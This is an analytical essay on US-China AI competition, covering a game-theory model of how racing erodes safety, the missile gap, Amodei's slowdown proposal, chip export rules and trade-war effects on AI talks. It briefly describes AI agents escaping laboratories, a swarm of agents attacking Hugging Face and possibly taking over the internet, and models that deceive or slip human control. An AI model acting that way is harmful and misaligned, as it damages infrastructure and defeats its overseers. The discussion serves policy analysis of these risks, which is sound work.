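
Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people rarely specify what they mean by leading in AI. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if its systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, whichever country had the higher test scores.

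The United States and China are each ahead in some area of AI. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites Fortune's reports that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power, while Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year. When a customer chooses a Chinese model, an American company loses that customer, but the market is growing fast enough for both to gain. Military advantage is closer to zero-sum, because one side's better drones make the other side less safe.

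The United States and China both benefit from preventing AI accidents and misuse. American companies gain nothing if an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in Shanghai, and Chinese hospitals are safer if a laboratory in San Francisco prevents an escape. Even Trump, who called the technology "almost completely good" at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, said that it had some bad elements and that people had to watch it.

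Treasury Secretary Bessent made the same distinction when describing the Shenzhen understanding on human control of weapons. He told CNBC that the rule had "nothing to do with competition" and that rivalry over AI would not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent is right that neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But commanders also want to act faster than the enemy, and waiting for a human to approve each decision slows them down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to gain this speed. He supports the understanding but worries that without clear limits, officers under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations. Both governments therefore have an interest in the rule before a war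 but would be tempted to make exceptions once one began. VOA also found that the rule appears in no written statement from the Shenzhen talks, which makes such exceptions easier.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show what happens to precautions when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

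Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The second case is roughly the view of someone who believes there is no second place in AI.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain from cutting is εse/µ. The cost is that, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. That comes to ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the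 cost, which gives

s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

A high µ means skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. With µ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the safety level is only 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

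| | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and so does having fewer teams in the cases shown here. However, adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner will probably be strong enough not to gamble. Knowledge of capabilities makes the race riskier than complete ignorance does, because a team that learns it is weak has reason to take chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to hurry.

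This last result is only a weak argument against Bessent's wish for more openness between the two countries, because rivals can't stay ignorant of each other's capabilities. Companies publish their models' test scores, and rivals can try the models themselves. At moderate enmity, the race is also safer when every team knows all the teams' positions than when each knows only its own. And a warning that an agent has reached a foreign network is mostly about an accident and gives little information about who is ahead.

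When every team knows the others' capabilities, we can also work out how much safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, where e measures how much it hates losing. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose more safety if its lead is bigger, but less if the second team hates losing more.

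The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one finish line, that the first AI across it is decisive, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other and that teams can't make agreements. In the real race, companies release new AI systems every few months, and accidents like the one at Hugging Face happen while there is still time to learn from them. Some safety work also improves the product, because customers want an agent that does what they ask. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The effect of enmity is more believable because it holds in all three versions of the model.

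### The missile gap

Even mistaken beliefs about a rival can increase hostility. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence analysts soon predicted that the Soviet military might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States would have. Senator John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

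President Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large deployment of Soviet missiles. He couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights, and the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistaken belief that he had a large missile force by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

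By September 1961, pictures from the first spy satellites had led analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably about four, and the United States was ahead.

The Kennedy administration kept building anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. American officials had also announced in October 1961 that they were far ahead. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the weakness they had exposed. The Soviet Union then expanded its long-range force until it overtook the American one around 1970.

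A false American belief about the Soviet missile programme helped to start a US build-up that continued after better evidence had refuted the belief, and the build-up gave the Soviet Union good reason to catch up. American fear was not the only cause of the Soviet arsenal. Khrushchev made real threats over Berlin and bluffed about his missiles, and Soviet generals would have wanted more of them in any case.

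Trump claims the US is ahead of China in AI, so if Americans repeated the mistake of the missile gap, they would probably be misjudging China's aims rather than its capabilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thinks many already are. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. In his view, American companies and security commentators had done much to spread the story that it was, which helped to justify faster development and weaker regulation. If Chinese leaders also came to believe they were in such a race, they might start one.

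In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, published in MIT Technology Review in January 2025, Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo made the more practical argument that American chip controls had pushed Chinese developers to do more with less, so neither country could count on a lasting lead. They added that the rivalry kept the two countries from working together against criminals and terrorists. Their judgement that the gap between the best models had nearly disappeared looks premature, since Kumari reports that Fortune still puts American companies months ahead. Their point about efficiency has held up better. According to the same reports, some Chinese models can do about three quarters of the engineering tasks that one company tracks, at about a fifth of the cost of American ones.

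Hostile language may also make it harder for elected governments to cooperate. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to work with it against a common threat. Falcucci concedes that the study did not cover the leaders who make such decisions, which limits what it can prove. He suggests talking about what both sides could lose.

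### Is Beijing running the same race?

Chinese policy documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The government's main programme, "AI Plus", dates from August 2025 and aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services. Its best-known targets are more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no comparable target for AGI or superintelligence. Xi Jinping has also emphasised practical applications and independence from foreign suppliers.

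Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. The government hasn't stopped either company. It may regard such talk as harmless marketing, or it may be content to let companies try, then take an interest if one succeeds.

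In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a state that so readily suppresses potential harms isn't already slowing AI research. Three explanations would produce much the same outward conduct. Chinese leaders may not expect superintelligence soon and may see AI as an industrial technology with some dangerous uses. They may want the most powerful systems and be keeping quiet about it. Or they may be happy to slow down, but not alone.

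The chip shortage makes the evidence even harder to interpret. A country with a small share of the world's computing power would sensibly concentrate on cheap, useful models whether or not it wanted to build superintelligence. Chinese companies' restraint at the frontier might therefore result from the shortage, in which case it could disappear if they had more chips.

Beijing sees frontier models as a serious threat. Eleven days before Xi met Trump in Washington, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about American systems that can find software vulnerabilities "at scale" and carry out complex hacking, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He described these capabilities as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. A government that believes this has a defensive reason to want equally strong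 models, and Americans could easily mistake its efforts to catch up for a bid to win.

Chhabra distinguishes between the races to reach the frontier, to spread AI products around the world, and to put them to use at home. China is clearly competing in the last two. There is little evidence that its government is rushing towards superintelligence, so Americans who cite such an effort to justify taking risks at the frontier are overstating what is known.

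### Amodei's case for slowing down while ahead

Amodei (2026), who also wants to slow the race, gives the most important reply to its critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He published the essay on 12 September, twelve days before Xi's visit to the White House.

Amodei says he changed his mind for two reasons. He believes AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents that is more capable but no worse behaved could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

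He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those risks in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He doesn't want companies to stop training models.

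The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Anthropic has committed to doing this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

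China limits how far the second step can go. As Bauschard reports it, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears that the Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

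Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. He expects these measures, together with better security at AI companies, to increase the lead over the next three to five years. In testimony submitted on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) had already told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor in China's progress that the United States could control.

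Anthropic would profit from these measures, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Others with less to gain have reached similar conclusions. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the American lead, to gain time and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They are less sure than Amodei that slowing down would do more good than harm.

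Bauschard objects that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, since Amodei considers both possibilities. Bauschard is more persuasive when he points out that a huge American lead might make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort.

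### Can the United States keep its lead and still make a deal?

Slowing down for safety work uses up a country's lead if its rival does not slow down too. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. China catches up after sixteen months, and the Americans have gained eight months for safety work. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a lead of that length, or China would have to slow down as well.

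China might slow down without meaning to. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers copy American models on a large scale, they would have less to copy. Chip controls would hold them back too, but Amodei estimates that the extra lead would take three to five years to build up, while the dangerous swarm could arrive within one year. New controls would come too late for that danger, so his argument depends heavily on the lead the United States already has.

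The race model gives another reason for caution. With a lead of 0.3 and a rival whose enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. Suppose new controls extend the lead to 0.4, but the rival's resentment raises its enmity to 0.8. The safety level then falls to 0.5, making the race more dangerous despite the longer lead. If enmity had risen only to 0.6, the safety level would have been 0.67, and the controls would have made the race safer. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, but a government that restricts chips has good reason to avoid insulting its rival as well.

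In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an essay by Amodei, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

Beijing has so far treated the controls and the rhetoric as one thing. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for containing China. China Daily saw it as an attempt to slow China's advance and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. It compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Yet the China Daily article also said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, and called the planned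 dialogue an opportunity to do so.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told NPR that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier computing power.

What is lost depends on what the two sides are agreeing to. Washington could warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent, or agree that humans must decide on major attacks, without reducing the American lead or lifting its chip controls. Amodei himself accepts that an agreement must either be strongly verifiable or be limited enough that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. His list of possible agreements starts with bans on certain dangerous uses and tests for the most acute risks, then moves on to a world standards body and limits on how fast AI improves itself. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of development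 would be much harder to achieve, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

A limit on the pace of AI development would also lock in which country is ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The Cold War offers some support for this. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban while far behind in long-range missiles, but agreed to limit the number of those missiles only in 1972, after it had caught up. If Beijing reasons the same way, Washington can keep a long lead and still reach narrow agreements, but it probably can't also get a joint slowdown.

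A lead in AI helps safety only if the leading country uses the extra time for it. When Amodei published his essay, Trump dismissed the idea of slowing down and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. His administration has since tightened the chip controls without adopting the slower pace that was supposed to justify them. In November, Bessent said that the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials could judge whether the lead is for competition or responsible leadership by watching whether American companies slow down while they are ahead, since a country that wanted only to dominate would have little reason to do so.

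## How does a trade war affect talks on AI safety?

The American lead in AI depends partly on export controls on chips, and China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The AI Dialogue began during a pause in a tariff war, and both governments have kept adding restrictions during the pause.

### From the tariff war to the truce

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods soon after he returned to office in January 2025, accusing China of helping fentanyl reach the United States, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*. In April he announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. China retaliated and Trump raised his tariffs again, until American duties on Chinese goods peaked at 145% and Chinese duties on American goods at 125%, according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026).

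China gained more leverage from its minerals than from its tariffs. In the same month, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements used in magnets for electric motors and missiles. Some American carmakers ran short within weeks.

AI chips became part of the trade bargaining that summer. In April the US government had stopped Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, from selling China the H20, a weaker chip it had made to comply with earlier controls. American officials defended the restriction as a matter of national security. The government reversed it in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of the deal over rare earth magnets.

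The next escalation began on 29 September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, when the US Commerce Department issued its affiliates rule. The rule extended export restrictions from blacklisted companies to any company they owned by half or more, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China widened its rare earth controls to cover some foreign products containing Chinese material. Chinese officials would also review, case by case, any application to use the minerals for the most advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff.

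After Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China did the same with its October controls. China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in December 2024 in retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip controls. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and mines 36% of its antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

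The truce lowered tariffs without removing them. The effective American rate on Chinese goods was 22.8% in July 2026, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The Congressional Research Service calculated a rate of about 36.5% on Chinese goods and 31% on American goods entering China. Trade in goods between the two countries fell by nearly 30% in 2025.

### Chip policy during the truce

Trump loosened one chip control within weeks of Busan, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, moved such sales to case-by-case review, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), sellers may ship no more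 than half as many of each product to China as to customers in the United States, the chips may not go to military users, and the buyer must stop unauthorised outsiders from using them remotely.

Bessent said in November that few orders had followed and attributed this to China's efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent better chips than they could buy. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether this covered selling a Chinese company time on the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Singer and colleagues suggested that Washington may have left the gap open on purpose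 because it let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business for American cloud providers and preserved a threat for later use.

The US government was already preparing to act before the September summit. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping China's remote rentals of the chips, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them. At the summit, the two governments extended the trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Bank of America had told its clients that most China analysts expected a one-year extension.

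### What the November rule requires

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS released its rule on renting computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips subject to US export controls to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give companies from China or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power.

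BIS measures computing power by "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. The law firm WilmerHale considers this low, because the Biden-era rule that BIS has now formally withdrawn would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

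The rule also requires operators to get permission before they switch installed chips to serving Chinese customers above the limit (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

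To reduce smuggling, BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose. Shipments to American companies are exempt if the supplier reports them every month.

### What the rule could cost China

The Institute for Progress estimates that China has computing power equal to 4.6 million H100 chips in 2026, including about 1 million that it rents abroad. Before the new rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented. If China lost all of its rented capacity and replaced none of it, the 2027 total would be 6 million, an increase of about 30% from today instead of about 90%. The institute attributes another 7% of the 8.8 million to smuggling. If that ended too, the total would be about 5.4 million.

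These totals probably understate the effect on frontier models. Training one takes a large group of powerful chips linked closely together, and much of China's domestic capacity isn't organised that way. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of all Chinese computing power but a third of what Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. All the estimates are uncertain. In April, before it built a new model of Chinese supply, ChinaTalk put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

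The new restrictions may already be affecting two companies. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to an anonymous source interviewed by Reuters. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, could go from about six months between major releases to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin describes another possible cause of delay. American companies have been blocking Chinese developers from training on American models' answers, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects this to hurt updates to existing models sooner than the chip rule hurts new ones.

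Chinese chips can't soon make up the difference. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues for strict controls. In his testimony, he cites an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as the United States.

But the damage depends on enforcement. BIS will judge each licence application separately and could grant most of them. A company could also challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal power to impose the whole rule, because BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress never passed. Smugglers may also take some of the lost business. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips were still likely reaching China, including purchases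 by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### A chip is both merchandise and a safety problem

Nvidia sells chips for profit, and developers of dangerous AI can't work without them. Any decision about chips therefore affects both trade and safety, even if officials have only one in mind.

The conditions on H200 sales show officials trying to serve both commercial and security aims. They would have no reason to limit China to half the American volume if the chip were an ordinary product, and they would not sell it at all if they considered it simply too dangerous for China to have. An American official can fairly defend the November rule as a way to keep dangerous models out of the hands of a government that won't let outsiders inspect them, but China's commerce ministry can also fairly call it a trade restriction, since it stops Chinese companies from buying a service they had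 been buying openly.

Licensing decisions will again involve both safety and trade. Suppose a Malaysian data centre applies in January to keep serving Moonshot. An official concerned with safety would want to know how Moonshot tests its models for loss of control, while a trade negotiator would want to know what China might offer in return for approval, perhaps a longer pause on its mineral controls. According to ChinaTalk, BIS hasn't said which considerations it will weigh. If it grants the licence as part of a trade deal, as happened with the H20, Chinese officials will reasonably conclude that the safety argument was negotiable. They may then discount American warnings about other dangers.

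### The same officials handle tariffs and AI

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations. The round also covered tariff reductions, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry reported several points of consensus on trade, but on AI it said only that the dialogue had taken place.

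Bessent and He, who are in charge of the talks, are each senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, but neither can keep the trade dispute out of the discussions. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule. The Treasury has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which China's commerce ministry denounced on 1 December in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. When Bessent asks for openness about accidents at Chinese laboratories, He Lifeng might reasonably worry that an honest account of what a model can do would be used to justify more sanctions.

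Bessent and He can also get through only so much in a day. The New York talks lasted about eight hours and covered everything on the ministry's list. A specialist delegation could spend that long defining an AI incident, but it would need permission from Bessent and He to agree to anything.

### New restrictions before a summit look like bad faith

Beijing objected to the rule the day after BIS released it. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. In these statements, neither ministry identified a specific promise that the rule had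 broken.

How much such a rule should lower Chinese trust depends on how likely a sincere American government would be to issue it. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is an even chance that Washington means to keep its word. He thinks a sincere administration would issue this sort of rule in the week of a summit with probability 0.2, and an insincere one with probability 0.6. His estimate of American sincerity should then fall from 0.5 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. But if he thinks a sincere administration is so poorly coordinated that it would issue the rule with probability 0.5, his estimate should fall only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.3), or about 0.45.

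The evidence favours the milder conclusion. BIS had been studying the rentals since at least August, and American specialists had spent a year asking for a rule. A scandal at Nvidia and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections then gave the administration reasons to hurry that were unrelated to Shenzhen. Chinese officials seem to have understood this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they blamed divisions within the administration for the curbs and saw good relations with Trump as their best protection.

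Poor coordination between departments is a weak defence of the rule, though, because the department in charge of the AI Dialogue wrote it. The rule is also harder to excuse because BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals, which would mean that Chinese companies and their suppliers had been breaking American law for three years without anyone telling them. American lawyers mocked the claim in The National Law Review. A Chinese negotiator could ask whether Washington might one day reinterpret an agreement on AI in the same way.

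### Deadlines and retaliation crowd the agenda

The next AI exchange was due in November, and trade disputes filled the last week of that month. On Tuesday 24 November, China extended its pause on the minerals ban, three days before the pause would have expired. On Wednesday, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners with excess manufacturing capacity, including 20% on China. The following Monday, China's commerce ministry set out new export controls on advanced robots, and hours later three American departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China.

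The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the 20% tariff is consistent with China's earlier agreement with the Trump administration, but that Washington has threatened to double it if trade talks collapse. The robot controls also affect AI directly. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) reports that they cover both walking robots and the software for training the AI models that control them.

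The coming weeks are no emptier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump expects to meet Xi |
| 29 December | China's robot controls take effect |
| End of December | US aims to finish its investigation of manufacturing overcapacity |
| 10 January 2027 | Trade truce ends, along with China's pause on its wider rare earth controls |
| 19 January | Public comments close on the US chip rule |
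| 27 January | China's pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends |
| 17 February | Foreign data centres need licences to go on serving Chinese companies above the limit |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the minerals extension ends at about the same time as the tariff deal (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). She stressed that China has only suspended the restrictions. Its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to American military users remain in place. With such short extensions, the same few officials have to renegotiate every couple of months.

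It would be sensible for Bessent and He to deal with minerals first, because a missed deadline there would stop shipments, while a missed deadline on AI safety would have no immediate effect. The Miami summit could help if the presidents use it to set a date for the AI exchange. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that American officials have cut back the rest of the G20 agenda and treat the event largely as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting. But the summit falls less than four weeks before the truce ends, so trade will probably take up most of the leaders' time.

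### Domestic politics punishes concessions

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and CEO, has been the best-known opponent of chip controls in the American industry.

The affair exposed a quarrel inside the administration. Alice Huang has ties to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed. Critics also accused Lutnick, the commerce secretary, of holding up action against smuggling. In an unusual step for a Commerce Department agency, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council when it announced its November rule.

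When asked on 20 November whether the cabinet disagreed over China, Bessent said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions, but those instructions were hard to predict. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and it reinstated him on 23 November, a week after the rule came out. In a Bloomberg report that Hindustan Times republished, former CIA official Dennis Wilder called this "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump still believed in technology exports to China. ChinaTalk drew a similar conclusion from the opposite point of view and doubted whether Commerce would now enforce the rule.

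The scandal affects the AI talks mainly by limiting what American officials can offer. Anyone who licenses chips for a Chinese company now risks being accused of doing Beijing's work. The pressure will probably grow when the new Congress meets in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, says Democrats are signalling that they will push the administration to enforce or restore strict controls. So even if China offered a real safety measure in return for access to chips, the administration might not dare to accept.

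Domestic politics can sometimes favor cooperation. Republicans lost ground in farming states, so Trump would benefit politically from Chinese purchases of American crops. Xi faces a major party congress in 2027 and has reason to want calm relations until then. But an American president would find it harder to win votes with an agreement on how to report AI systems that escape human control than with soybean sales.

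### Did the trade war hold the talks back?

A trade war can help AI diplomacy as well as damage it. The trade negotiations produced the AI agreements of 2026. Bessent and He already met regularly to manage the tariffs, so the two governments could use the same people, meetings and working relationship when they decided to talk about AI. Without the trade war, they would have had to create all of that. The timing of events also suggests that trade conflict does not simply prevent talks.

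| Period | Trade relations | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 2024 | No tariff war, but wider US chip controls and the Chinese minerals ban | One official round at Geneva, then the Lima statement on nuclear weapons |
| April–October 2025 | Tariff war | None |
| November 2025–April 2026 | Truce | None announced |
| May–September 2026 | Truce, with Chinese retaliation in August | AI Dialogue and incident channel agreed |
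| November 2026 | Truce, with the new US chip rule | Understanding on military AI, but no confirmed exchange |

The talks under Biden stalled almost a year before the tariff war, so a dialogue can evidently fail without one. There was already some tension over trade, though, since Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars on the day of the Geneva meeting. The truce in Busan wasn't enough to start a dialogue, since the agreement in Beijing came half a year later.

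New restrictions have not stopped the talks. In early August 2026, China tightened controls on drone parts and put six American entities on a countermeasures list in response to American telecommunications and homeland security measures. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that China called this response "generally restrained". The AI talks went ahead as planned the next month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that in November the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting called for closer coordination on AI risks without mentioning the three-day-old chip rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further, according to the Bloomberg report in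 Hindustan Times.

It is harder to say whether the truce was necessary. The only AI talks under Trump have taken place during it, but frontier models also became more alarming in the same months. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built earlier in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns. Either change could explain why the two governments agreed to talk in May, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

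The survival of the AI Dialogue and the incident channel is also weaker evidence than it seems that talks can withstand a trade war. Neither has yet required either government to give anything up, so Beijing would not avoid any concessions by cancelling them in protest. An agreement that required China to open its laboratories might not have survived the November rule. Trade conflict could also make the talks less useful without ending them. For example, Chinese engineers might say less for fear of sanctions, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that.

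Chip controls probably affect the talks more than tariffs do. Chinese officials complained about the controls at Geneva in 2024, and their angriest statements of the past month were about the rental rule rather than the planned 20% tariff. But outsiders can't tell whether the rule affected the AI exchange planned for late November.

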